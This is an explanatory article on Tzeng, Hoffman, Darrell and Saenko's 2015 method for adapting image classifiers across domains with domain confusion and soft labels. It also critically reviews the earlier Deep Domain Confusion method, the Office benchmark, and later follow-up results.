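# Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks (Tzeng, Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko, 2015)

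## The problem of domain shift and the first attempt, Deep Domain Confusion (2014)

*Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015) is a paper by Eric Tzeng, Judy Hoffman, Trevor Darrell and Kate Saenko, published at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). It describes how to adapt an image classifier to a new setting in which only a few images, or only some categories of object, have labels. The method learns image features that are hard to trace to either the old or the new setting, and it transfers information from the old setting about which categories resemble each other. It builds on a simpler method, Deep Domain Confusion (DDC), which Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues published in 2014.

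"Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks" uses a household robot as its motivating example. A manufacturer trains the robot to recognize thousands of common objects from standard image databases and ships it to a customer. Objects in the house look different from the database photographs, so the robot recognizes them less accurately. Enough labelled photographs from the house would fix this, but no owner will supply them. Tzeng et al. think it reasonable to expect a handful of labels for a few types of object, plus whatever unlabelled images the robot collects as it operates.

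### Domain shift

The source domain is the setting with plentiful labelled images, and the target domain is the new setting in which the classifier must work. Domain shift is the difference between their image distributions, which lowers accuracy on the target. *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (Saenko, Kulis and colleagues, 2010) lists changes in camera, resolution, lighting, background, viewpoint and post-processing as its usual causes. In the paper's experiments, a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, reached 54% accuracy over 31 object categories when the training and test images came from the same domain, but only 20% when the test images came from a very different one. A nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 61% to 19%.

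Large image collections show the same problem, even when their makers wanted variety. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) demonstrated this by training a classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets to predict which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Differences in subject matter explain part of this (some datasets favour city scenes, others landscapes), but the classifier still scored 61%, against 20% by chance, on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The bias also hurt recognition. Classifiers trained to find images containing cars averaged 53.4% precision on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others.

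Bigger and more varied datasets have not removed the effect. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with three web-scale collections. A modern network correctly identified which collection a new image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. AlexNet, the 2012 network on which both DDC and the 2015 method are built, reached 77.8%.

The game also measures domain shift, since a classifier can separate source from target more easily when the domains are further apart. In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) applied a measure of this kind to AlexNet and were surprised to find that the two domains were easier to tell apart from the network's features than from raw ones. Deep features make categories more distinct, and apparently domains as well.

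### The network, and why fine-tuning fails

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which pass small learned filters over the image, followed by three fully connected layers (fc6, fc7 and fc8), in which every unit combines all the outputs of the layer before. Layers fc6 and fc7 output 4,096 numbers each, and fc8 outputs one score per category. The group started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The image's representation is the vector of features that enters the final classification layer.

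The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ categories into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of category $y$ is $-\log p_y$. The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct category a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01.

The usual way to adapt such a network is fine-tuning, or continuing the training on labelled images from the new setting. "Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks" estimates that this may take hundreds or thousands of labelled images per category. With only a few, a network with so many adjustable weights tends to fit their peculiarities. The paper reports a test with ImageNet as the source and Caltech-256, another photograph collection, as the target, on 40 shared categories. Fine-tuning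 on the target images alone gave 36.6%, 60.9% and 67.7% accuracy with one, three and five labelled images per category, all below the accuracy of a network trained only on source images. On the smaller Office dataset, however, three target labels per category were enough for target-only training to beat source-only training on average.

However, the robot's owner labels only some categories, and more photographs of those will not help with the rest. The cross-entropy loss on a labelled mug falls whenever the probability of any other category falls, so fine-tuning on mugs and bottles lowers the score for keyboards. If the owner labelled no keyboards, nothing in the target data raises that score again.

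### The Office dataset

Saenko and colleagues built the Office dataset in 2010 to study domain shift, and both DDC and the 2015 method use it as a main test. It covers 31 categories of office objects, such as keyboards, file cabinets and laptops, in three domains. The Amazon domain consists of product photographs from the online shop, mostly in studio lighting and from one standard viewpoint, with about 90 images per category. For the DSLR domain, the researchers photographed objects in an office, five per category, with a high-resolution digital camera. For the Webcam domain, they photographed the same objects with a cheap camera that produced noisy 640 by 480 pixel images.

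The shift between DSLR and Webcam is mild because the objects are the same and mainly the camera differs. Amazon→Webcam (Amazon as source, Webcam as target) is much harder, and most of the argument about DDC concerns that pair.

Saenko and colleagues report that the Office database has 4,652 images, and later papers repeat the number. The three sets that researchers use for the 31 categories total only 4,110. *OTAdapt* (2022) lists 2,817 Amazon, 498 DSLR and 795 Webcam images. The larger total probably includes separate photographs of 17 specific products, which the 2010 database also held. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen (2021), in *Adaptiope*, also found systematic problems in the dataset and cleaned it by hand. According to *Bures Joint Distribution Alignment with Dynamic Margin for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), the cleaning affected 834 of the 2,817 Amazon images, some because their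 labels were ambiguous and some because they came from another domain. Given these faults, differences of about a point on Office deserve little weight.

The standard protocol deliberately keeps the training data small. Researchers sample 20 labelled images per category when Amazon is the source and 8 when DSLR or Webcam is, for a total of 620 or 248 source images. In supervised adaptation they add 3 labelled target images per category, while in unsupervised adaptation the method may use only unlabelled target images. They average the results over several random splits.

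### How DDC works

DDC adds a penalty to ordinary training. The penalty grows when source and target images produce different features, and it needs no target labels. Its measure of difference is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. In its general form, which Liu and Gandy (2026) set out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, MMD takes a whole class of functions and finds the one whose average differs most between the two distributions. DDC uses the simplest version, the distance between the average source features and the average target features:

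$$\text{MMD} = \left\| \mu_S - \mu_T \right\|, \qquad \mu_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(s_i), \qquad \mu_T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi(t_j)$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the source images, $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the target images, and $\phi$ turns an image into its representation, so $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the two averages. Training minimizes a joint loss,

$$L = L_C + \lambda \cdot \text{MMD}^2$$

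where $L_C$ is the classification loss on whatever labelled images exist, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Both terms are necessary. A network could bring MMD to zero by giving every image the same features, which would make classification impossible. Tzeng and colleagues warn that a large $\lambda$ leads towards this collapse and a very small one has no effect. They chose 0.25.

They inserted a new, narrower layer into AlexNet and applied the penalty there, reasoning that a narrow layer leaves less room to memorize details of the source images. MMD also guided the design of this layer:

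1. To decide where the layer should go, they ran source and target images through the pretrained network and computed MMD at each fully connected layer. It was lowest at fc7, so the new layer went after fc7. As a check, they applied a simple older adaptation method to the features of each layer on one Amazon→Webcam split. Accuracy was highest at fc7 and lowest at fc6, the same order that MMD gave.
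2. To decide how wide it should be, they trained networks with widths from 64 to 4,096 units, doubling each time, and kept the width with the lowest MMD, which was 256. This was not the width with the best test accuracy, but it avoided the extremes, where accuracy suffered.
3. They then trained the whole network on the joint loss. Labelled images fed the classification term and all images fed the MMD term, batch by batch. The new layers learned ten times faster than the pretrained ones, because they started from scratch.

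This way of making design choices is practical because target accuracy can't be measured without target labels, and MMD can be used for tuning instead.

### Results without target labels

On Amazon→Webcam, DDC reached 59.4% with no target labels. Tzeng and colleagues compared it with six earlier methods (accuracy in %):

| Method | What it does | Amazon→Webcam | DSLR→Webcam | Webcam→DSLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
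| GFK | interpolates between source and target subspaces | 15.0 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| SA | aligns the two subspaces with a linear map | 15.3 | 50.1 | 56.9 |
| DA-NBNN | adapts a nearest-neighbour classifier | 23.3 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| DLID | trains a network on mixtures between the domains | 26.1 | 68.9 | 84.9 |
| DaNN | trains a two-layer network with an MMD penalty | 35.0 | 70.5 | 74.3 |
| DeCAF6 | uses ImageNet features without fine-tuning | 52.2 | 91.5 | – |
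| DDC | trains a deep network with an MMD penalty | 59.4 | 92.5 | 91.7 |

The features account for most of the gap between the top and bottom of this table. DeCAF6 does no adaptation and still beats every other earlier method it can be compared with. DaNN already had an MMD penalty, but on a shallow network. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) later ran GFK on features from a deep network fine-tuned on the source, and it scored 54.7% on Amazon→Webcam, compared with 15.0% here. The later test used all the source images instead of 20 per category, so the comparison is loose, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

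A fairer test of DDC compares it with the same deep network fine-tuned on the source images without the MMD penalty. The 2014 paper reports this comparison only as a pair of learning curves on one Amazon→Webcam split. The plain network improved faster at first, then began to overfit the source and ended with lower accuracy. Long and colleagues compared the two on all six pairs of domains, using all the source images. On Amazon→Webcam, the plain network scored 61.6% and DDC 61.8%. Their averages over the six pairs were 70.1% and 70.6%. DDC gained most on Webcam→Amazon (49.8% to 52.2%) and did slightly worse than the plain network on the two easy pairs.

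Long and colleagues were presenting a competing method, and their version of DDC used a Gaussian kernel, a more sensitive form of MMD than the difference of averages. The penalty may also help more when source images are scarce. In the 2015 paper, a source-only network under the 20-image protocol scored 56.5% on Amazon→Webcam, about three points below DDC's 59.4%, though the test images differed slightly. The penalty itself therefore seems to add between zero and three points on this pair, far less than the table suggests.

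### What DDC left undone

One weakness is that DDC "aligns sample means only", as Sun and Saenko note (Saenko also co-wrote the DDC paper). Suppose a feature takes the values −1 and +1 equally often on source images and is always 0 on target images. Both averages are 0, so DDC's penalty is 0, even though that feature alone is enough to tell the domains apart. More generally, Liu and Gandy explain that MMD is a true distance between distributions only for characteristic kernels, such as the Gaussian, where a kernel is the function that defines which comparisons MMD makes. The linear kernel, which amounts to comparing averages, is not characteristic. Long and colleagues add that DDC adapts only one layer, although several of the upper layers transfer poorly.

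A better distance would still leave the categories unmatched. Suppose source mugs have the feature value +1 and source keyboards −1, while in the target the values are reversed. If each domain has equal numbers of mugs and keyboards, the two distributions are identical, and any distance that ignores labels would be zero. Yet a classifier trained on the source would get every target image wrong. Real features are unlikely to swap completely, but partial mismatches occur. When Long and colleagues plotted DDC's features for a Caltech-to-Webcam task, the target categories did not line up well with the source categories. The 2014 paper's own plot shows Amazon and Webcam monitors in one cluster, but that network had trained with some target labels.

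DDC's penalty does not depend on an image's category. Any target labels are used only in the classification loss, which does not help with the robot's unlabelled keyboards. The 2015 paper replaces MMD with a trained domain classifier and adds soft labels, which use the few labelled target images to transfer what the source network learned about similarities between categories.

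## How the 2015 method works: domain confusion and soft labels

The 2015 method trains a single network on source and target images together, with the same weights for both. It keeps AlexNet's layers, with conv1 to fc7 computing the representation and fc8 turning it into category scores. Tzeng and colleagues added a domain classifier layer, fcD, beside fc8. It takes the fc7 features and outputs two probabilities, one for source and one for target.

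Training minimizes a joint loss:

$$L = L_C + \lambda L_{\text{conf}} + \nu L_{\text{soft}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01, \quad \nu = 0.1$$

$L_C$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on hard labels, which assign all the probability to the correct category. The domain confusion loss $L_{\text{conf}}$ falls as the domain classifier becomes less certain which domain an image came from. The soft label loss $L_{\text{soft}}$ falls as the network's output on a target image approaches its typical output for source images of the same category. The domain classifier has a separate loss, $L_D$, which is not part of the sum.

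| Loss | Images it uses | Layers it changes |
|---|---|---|
| $L_C$ | labelled source images, and apparently labelled target images | conv1 to fc8 |
| $L_{\text{conf}}$ | all source and target images, labelled or not | conv1 to fc7 |
| $L_{\text{soft}}$ | labelled target images | conv1 to fc8 |
| $L_D$ | all source and target images, labelled or not | fcD |

Training goes as follows:

1. Start from a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on the labelled source images. The result is the source network.
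2. Run the source images through the source network and average its outputs for each category. These averages are the soft labels, and they stay fixed from then on.
3. Starting from the source network's weights, train on the joint loss with a learning rate of 0.001, updating the domain classifier along the way.

The table says "apparently" because the 2015 paper is unclear about whether the method trains on hard target labels. Its equation for the joint loss includes labelled target images in $L_C$, but its section on soft labels describes soft labels as replacing hard ones. The results fit the equation better, at least for one version of the method. In the supervised test on Office, a version with the confusion loss and no soft labels averaged 82.1%, compared with 66.2% for a source-only network and 81.5% for a network fine-tuned on hard labels from both domains. Unlabelled images alone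 are very unlikely to have added 16 points, so this version almost certainly trained on hard target labels. The group could still have dropped those labels whenever it added soft ones.

Gebru, Hoffman (who also co-wrote the 2015 paper) and Li built on the method in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Wild* (2017), sending labelled images from both domains to the hard-label classifier. On Office, they weighted the confusion loss at 0.1 and the soft label loss at 1, both ten times the 2015 values.

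The original code would settle the question. Tzeng and colleagues promised to release it once a conference accepted the paper. But Tzeng's doctoral thesis, *Adapting Across Domains by Aligning Representations and Images* (2020), reprints both the equation and the promise unchanged, and Hoffman's web page of code packages has no entry for this paper.

### Domain confusion

The domain classifier plays the dataset-guessing game of Torralba and Efros on the network's own features. If $f$ is the representation of an image and $\theta_D$ holds the weights of fcD, the classifier's output is $q = \text{softmax}(\theta_D^\top f)$. It learns by minimizing

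$$L_D = -\sum_{d} \mathbb{1}[y_D = d]\, \log q_d$$

where $y_D$ is the image's true domain and $\mathbb{1}[y_D = d]$ is 1 for that domain and 0 for the other. This is ordinary cross-entropy, with domains in place of categories. The confusion loss replaces the true domain with a uniform distribution over the $D = 2$ domains:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\sum_{d} \frac{1}{D} \log q_d$$

Suppose the domain classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1) for a source image, which is correct and fairly confident. Then $L_D = -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$, while $L_{\text{conf}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1) \approx 1.20$. If it outputs (0.5, 0.5), both losses are about 0.69, the minimum of $L_{\text{conf}}$. The wrong output (0.1, 0.9) also gives a confusion loss of 1.20. The loss should be high here too, because a domain classifier that is always wrong still separates the domains perfectly, since swapping its answers would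 make it always right.

The two losses pull in opposite directions. $L_D$ is low when the features reveal the domain, and $L_{\text{conf}}$ is low when they don't. Tzeng and colleagues therefore alternate between two updates, holding the other set of weights fixed each time:

$$\min_{\theta_D} L_D \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\theta_{\text{repr}}} L_{\text{conf}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{repr}}$ stands for the weights of conv1 to fc7. The separation matters. If the confusion loss could also change fcD, training could set all of that layer's weights to zero. The output would then be (0.5, 0.5) for every image and the confusion loss would reach its minimum, with the representation exactly as it was.

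A short calculation shows what an update does to the features. Let $w$ be the difference between fcD's weights for "source" and its weights for "target", and let $q_S$ be the probability it gives to "source". The derivative of the confusion loss with respect to the features is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{conf}}}{\partial f} = \left(q_S - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) w$$

Gradient descent moves features against this derivative. An image with $q_S = 0.9$ moves along $-w$, and one with $q_S = 0.1$ moves equally far along $+w$, so both approach the boundary where $q_S = 0.5$. The domain classifier then trains again and finds another direction in which the domains still differ, and the next update shrinks that difference.

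Because fcD is a single fully connected layer, it can only draw a flat boundary between the domains, which limits the differences the confusion loss can remove. If both domains count equally, the derivative of $L_D$ at zero weights is half the difference between the average target features and the average source features. When the averages are equal, the derivative is zero. Since $L_D$ is convex in fcD's weights, zero weights are then optimal, and the confusion loss has nothing left to correct. Like DDC's penalty, a fully trained fcD would fail to detect a feature that is −1 or +1 on source images and always 0 on target images.

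The 2015 loss also improves on DDC's penalty because it is harder to lower just by shrinking all the network's features. Shrinking them lowers DDC's penalty, but the domain classifier in the 2015 method can undo the shrinking with larger weights.

### Why confusion is not enough

Like any distance that ignores labels, the confusion loss doesn't penalize swapped categories. If the network gives target bottles the features of source mugs and target mugs the features of source bottles, in equal numbers, the domain classifier is at chance but every target image gets the wrong label.

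*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal version with one-dimensional images. Source images are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and are labelled 1 if they lie above −½. Target images are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and are labelled 1 if they lie below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both domains.

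Now let the representation add 1 to every source image and subtract 1 from every target image. Both domains then cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no domain classifier of any kind could tell them apart. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Whatever a classifier outputs at a given point is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so for every classifier $h$

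$$\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) = 1$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are its error rates on source and target. The better it does on the source, the worse it does on the target. A perfect classifier existed before the alignment, and the alignment destroyed it.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that identifies the missing ingredient:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d(S, T) + \min\left\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\right\}$$

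Here $d(S,T)$ measures how far apart the two feature distributions are, and $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the correct labelling rules in the two domains. The last term is the average disagreement between those rules. Training on source labels lowers $\varepsilon_S$ and domain confusion lowers $d$, but neither controls the disagreement, which is 1 in the aligned example.

Alignment also causes errors when the domains contain categories in different proportions. Suppose half the source images and nine-tenths of the target images are bottles. If the feature distributions match exactly, any classifier will label the same fraction of images as bottles in both domains, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound on this sum for two categories, which also covers partial alignment. Their bound is loose, giving only about 7% for these proportions.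 They note that it gives zero for their own swap example because the proportions there are equal.

They tested this on images of digits, using the gradient-reversal method, which is closely related to domain confusion. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to the different proportions of digits in the datasets. Ordinary overfitting to the source could also have contributed.

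Unlabelled data may not reveal such a failure. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example where the two domains don't overlap, and the observed data would be the same whether the target error was as low or as high as possible. An appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a case where matching the feature distributions does worse than random guessing on the target, even though training on the source without matching would have worked.

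These constructed examples show only that alignment can fail. The 2015 method starts from a network that already classifies more than half of the target images correctly on most pairs of Office domains, so most target bottles probably begin closer to the source bottles than to the source mugs. The low weight on the confusion loss also makes a complete swap unlikely. Partial mismatches are more likely, particularly between categories that look alike. If a few target bottles were labelled, training would penalize a mismatch for bottles, but categories with no target labels lack this protection.

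### Soft labels

Soft labels are meant to extend the benefit of target labels to categories that have none. Tzeng and colleagues took the idea from network distillation, which they credit to Ba and Caruana and to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce a large network's output probabilities instead of learning from hard labels. The probabilities carry more information than a hard label. For example, an output of 80% bottle, 15% mug and almost no keyboard shows that bottles resemble mugs but not keyboards.

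In ordinary distillation, the large network processes each training image and the small one copies its output for that image. If the source network processed target images in this way, domain shift would distort its outputs. The 2015 method avoids the problem by running the source network only on source images. The soft label for category $k$ is the average of its outputs over the $N_k$ source images of that category:

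$$l^{(k)} = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} \text{softmax}(z_i / \tau)$$

where $z_i$ holds the scores for image $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. Every labelled target bottle gets the same soft label, whatever the individual bottle looks like. The loss for a target image of category $y_T$ is the cross-entropy between this soft label and the network's own output at the same temperature:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i l_i^{(y_T)} \log p_i, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(\theta_C^\top f / \tau)$$

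where $\theta_C$ holds the weights of fc8. The temperature is necessary because a network trained on hard labels gives nearly all the probability to one category. An invented example with five categories shows the effect. The scores are for a source image of a bottle, and the last three columns give the probabilities at different temperatures:

| Category | Score | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 2$ | $\tau = 10$ |
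|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 8 | 0.951 | 0.768 | 0.314 |
| Mug | 5 | 0.047 | 0.171 | 0.233 |
| Chair | 1 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.156 |
| Laptop | 1 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.156 |
| Keyboard | 0 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.141 |

At temperature 1, the distribution barely shows the bottle's resemblance to mugs. At temperature 2, mug gets 17%, and at 10 the distribution is so flat that a bottle seems to resemble a chair almost as much as a mug. Tzeng and colleagues say they used a high temperature but do not give the value. Gebru and colleagues used 2 in their experiments on photographs of cars.

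To see why soft labels help a category without target labels, suppose the robot's owner labels some bottles and no mugs. With a hard label, the loss on a bottle is $-\log p_{\text{bottle}}$, and its derivative with respect to the mug score is

$$\frac{\partial L_C}{\partial z_{\text{mug}}} = p_{\text{mug}}$$

A softmax probability is never exactly zero, so the downward push on the mug score weakens as the probability shrinks but never stops. With a soft label, the derivative is

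$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{soft}}}{\partial z_{\text{mug}}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(p_{\text{mug}} - l_{\text{mug}}\right)$$

With a soft label, training stops changing the mug score when the network's probability for mug equals the soft label's value for mug. If the network's probability is 0.05 at temperature 2 and the soft label's value is 0.17, training raises the mug score.

If the equation for the joint loss is correct as written, the hard-label and soft-label losses both apply to the same labelled bottle, and the hard-label loss has ten times the weight. In the invented example at temperature 2, their effects balance when the probability of "mug" is about 0.065, well below the 0.17 in the soft label. Soft labels would then limit the damage done by hard labels but not fully preserve the similarity between bottles and mugs.

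Changing the mug score on target bottles also changes fc8's weights for mugs, so the network learns something about mugs from target images even when no target mugs are labelled. But it learns only how high a target bottle's mug score should be. That helps with target mugs to the extent that mugs and bottles change in similar ways between the domains, for example if the new camera blurs both. Labelled bottles help much less with keyboards, whose share of the bottle soft label is only 0.014. The benefit should therefore depend on which categories the owner labels.

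### Two checks of the mechanism

Tzeng and colleagues tested whether domain confusion hides the domain. They trained a support vector machine on fc7 features from 80 Amazon and 80 Webcam images to predict the domain, then tested it on the remaining images. It was right 99% of the time with features from the original ImageNet network, and 56% of the time with features from a network trained with the confusion loss.

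Testing with a newly trained classifier was a good choice, since the network's own domain classifier might be at chance only because it had failed to keep up with the changing features. The fall in accuracy from 99% to 56% is far too large to be noise, but the comparison is between an adapted network and one with no training on Office, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the confusion loss from that of the rest of the training. The 56% is also hard to interpret exactly. If the test used all the remaining images, about four-fifths of them came from Amazon, and the figure mostly reflects accuracy on that domain. A more flexible classifier, or one with more than 160 training images, might find differences that this one missed. The test also can't detect whether a category in one domain has been matched with a different category in the other, because the domains would be just as hard to tell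 apart.

The check on soft labels uses a single photograph of a monitor from the Webcam domain. In this experiment, 15 of the 31 categories had labelled target images, but monitor did not. The baseline network classified the photograph as a ring binder, while the adapted network classified it correctly. Tzeng and colleagues attribute the correction to the laptop category, which had labelled target images and whose soft label gives monitor a relatively high probability.

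This explanation fits the derivation above, but one chosen image can't establish it. The confusion loss might have corrected the photograph without soft labels. Monitors may also have benefited only because soft labels give every category some probability, whether or not it resembles a laptop. A direct test, which the 2015 paper doesn't report, would take the probability that the laptop soft label gives to monitors, spread it evenly over the other categories and retrain the network. If the network then classified the photograph as a ring binder again, the similarity between laptops and monitors would be the likely cause of the correction.

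## Results when few target labels exist, in 2015 and since

Tzeng and colleagues tested the 2015 method on Office with three target labels in each of the 31 categories, then with target labels in only 15 of them. In a third test, on ImageNet and Caltech-256, they varied the number of labels per category.

### Three labels in every category

The supervised test covered all six pairs of Office domains, with five random splits each. The table below gives accuracy in %. A, W and D stand for Amazon, Webcam and DSLR, and "source + target" means ordinary fine-tuning on hard labels from both domains.

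| Training | A→W | A→D | W→A | W→D | D→A | D→W | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 56.5 | 64.6 | 42.7 | 93.6 | 47.6 | 92.4 | 66.22 |
| Target only | 80.5 | 81.8 | 59.9 | 81.8 | 59.9 | 80.5 | 74.05 |
| Source + target | 82.5 | 85.2 | 65.2 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 93.9 | 81.50 |
| Confusion loss | 82.8 | 85.9 | 64.9 | 97.5 | 66.2 | 95.6 | 82.13 |
| Soft labels | 82.7 | 84.9 | 65.2 | 98.3 | 66.0 | 95.9 | 82.17 |
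| Both | 82.7 | 86.1 | 65.0 | 97.6 | 66.2 | 95.7 | 82.22 |

Target labels account for nearly all of the improvement. Ordinary training on the source images and three labelled target images per category raises the average by 15.3 points, and the two new losses add another 0.72. The standard errors for single source-target pairs are up to 1.2 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.4, so the 0.72-point gain is 1.8 standard errors. This is weak evidence that the new losses help, especially on a dataset with known labelling faults.

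Most of the gain also comes from the two easy pairs, DSLR→Webcam and Webcam→DSLR. On the four pairs that involve Amazon, the full method beats ordinary training by 0.3 points on average, and each of the four differences is smaller than its standard error. Tzeng and colleagues call ordinary training a strong baseline when there are enough target labels, and suggest that the new losses help by adding some regularization, which limits overfitting.

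DDC had already done about as well. In 2014, Tzeng and colleagues reported supervised scores for DDC on three of these pairs: 84.1% on Amazon→Webcam, 95.4% on DSLR→Webcam and 96.3% on Webcam→DSLR. The 2015 method scored 82.7%, 95.7% and 97.6%. DDC did better on Amazon→Webcam, the hard pair, but the averages are nearly equal, at 91.9% for DDC and 92.0% for the 2015 method. The 2015 paper doesn't cite DDC or compare with it, although the same four people had written the DDC paper with Ning Zhang. The best of the three earlier methods in its table reached 80.7% on Amazon→Webcam.

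It is unclear whether the confusion loss is better than MMD when every category has target labels. DDC's network had an extra 256-unit layer, and the 2014 paper gives no supervised score for that network without the MMD penalty. The 1.4-point difference on Amazon→Webcam could therefore come from the layer, the loss or the choice of splits.

### One, three or five labels

In the ImageNet→Caltech-256 test, each of five splits contained 5,534 ImageNet images and 4,366 Caltech images from the 40 shared categories, half for training and half for testing. Tzeng and colleagues limited the labelled target images to one, three or five per category, and also ran the method with none.

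"Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks" reports that its method clearly beat both source-only training and ordinary training on source and target labels. Combining both losses worked best overall. The advantage was largest with the fewest labels, and ordinary training began to catch up as labels were added. The paper gives these results only as curves, without stating the accuracies of the method or of its two main baselines.

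The method helps with three labels per category here but hardly at all on Office, possibly because the amount of source data differs. The ImageNet training half has about 69 images per category, so three target images make up only about 4% of the labelled data. On Office, with 8 or 20 source images per category, they make up 13% to 27%, so ordinary training already gives the target much more weight.

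### Categories with no target labels

The second Office test is closer to the household robot's situation. Tzeng and colleagues gave the network 10 labelled target images in each of 15 categories and measured accuracy on the other 16 categories. They call this semi-supervised adaptation.

| Pair | Source only | Confusion loss | Soft labels | Both | Gain from both (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
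| A→W | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 5.1 | 9.4% |
| A→D | 63.2 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 4.8 | 7.6% |
| W→A | 34.7 | 41.1 | 38.8 | 40.5 | 5.8 | 16.7% |
| D→A | 36.4 | 41.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 6.7 | 18.4% |
| W→D | 94.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 3.0 | 3.2% |
| D→W | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 0.7 | 0.8% |
| Average | 62.0 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 66.4 | 4.4 | |

The paper's conclusion claims an average relative improvement of 13% on the four most challenging shifts. These are the first four rows, and the figure is the mean of their relative gains:

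$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{5.1}{54.2} + \frac{4.8}{63.2} + \frac{5.8}{34.7} + \frac{6.7}{36.4}\right) \approx 0.130$$

The absolute gain on these pairs averages 5.6 points. The relative gain looks larger partly because two of the pairs start from about 35%.

These gains are much more reliable than the supervised ones, since each of the four is at least six times its standard error. Both losses also seem to contribute. On Amazon→Webcam, the confusion loss alone adds 1.0 point and soft labels alone add 2.6, while the two together add 5.1. But on Webcam→Amazon, the confusion loss does slightly better alone than with soft labels.

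It's unclear whether the confusion loss used unlabelled target images from the 16 held-out categories. The paper says in one sentence that no data from these categories was available during training, but elsewhere says only that they had no labelled target data. If the first statement is literally true, the loss compared source images of 31 categories with target images of 15, and any benefit to the held-out categories came from adapting to the other 15.

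A bigger problem is the choice of baseline. The full method used 150 target labels and the source-only network used none. The table does not include a network trained on those 150 images with hard labels, even though the paper argues that hard labels are ineffective in this setting. Such a network could score above or below the source-only network's 62.0%. Hard labels might improve the features for every category, which would make the method's true gain smaller than 4.4 points. They might instead bias the network towards the 15 labelled categories. The gain over hard labels would then be larger, but someone with those labels might do nearly as well as the full method by ignoring them.

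### The missing baseline

Two years later, while extending the 2015 method to photographs of cars, Gebru and colleagues added a baseline trained in the ordinary way on source and target labels. With Amazon as the source, the baseline scored 45.5% on held-out Webcam categories and the 2015 method scored 47.0%.

The difference of 1.5 points is small, and both scores are surprisingly low. The 2015 paper reported 59.3% for the method on this pair and 54.2% for source-only training. If the two experiments held out the same categories, hard labels lowered accuracy by about nine points, and the 2015 method recovered few of them. Weak source training probably doesn't explain the low scores, since Gebru and colleagues' source-only network scored 60.9% over all 31 categories, compared with 56.5% in the 2015 supervised test. But the splits may have differed, and Gebru and colleagues used loss weights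 ten times the original ones. They don't report a source-only score for the held-out categories, which would help explain the low results.

The car experiment is larger and more favourable to the method. The source images came from sales websites and the target images from Google Street View, where the cars are small, blurry and often partly hidden. The average car covers about 147,000 pixels in the first and 9,000 in the second. Gebru and colleagues used 170 types of car, with 71,030 images in total. A network trained on the website images was right 73.9% of the time on other website images and 8.5% of the time on Street View. They gave the network target labels for the 85 types with the most Street View images and tested it on the other 85:

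| Training | Held-out cars (%) | Held-out Webcam categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source + target | 4.1 | 45.5 |
| Source + target, with attributes | 7.5 | 45.3 |
| 2015 method | 12.3 | 47.0 |
| 2015 method, with attributes | 19.1 | 51.8 |

The 2015 method triples accuracy on held-out cars. Gebru and colleagues say that ordinary training overfits to the labelled types and generally lowers accuracy on the rest, and that the two losses counteract this. They don't test the losses separately in this setting. In a related test with no target labels, the confusion loss alone raised accuracy over all 170 types from 9.3% to 15.0%, so it may account for much of the improvement here too.

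Several types of car can share a make, model or body type. The target data may have no labelled 1998 Honda Accord sedan but probably has other Hondas and other sedans. Gebru and colleagues added a classifier for each of these attributes, with its own soft labels, and a loss that penalizes disagreement between the predicted type and the predicted attributes. Accuracy rose on 75% of the held-out types and fell on 10%.

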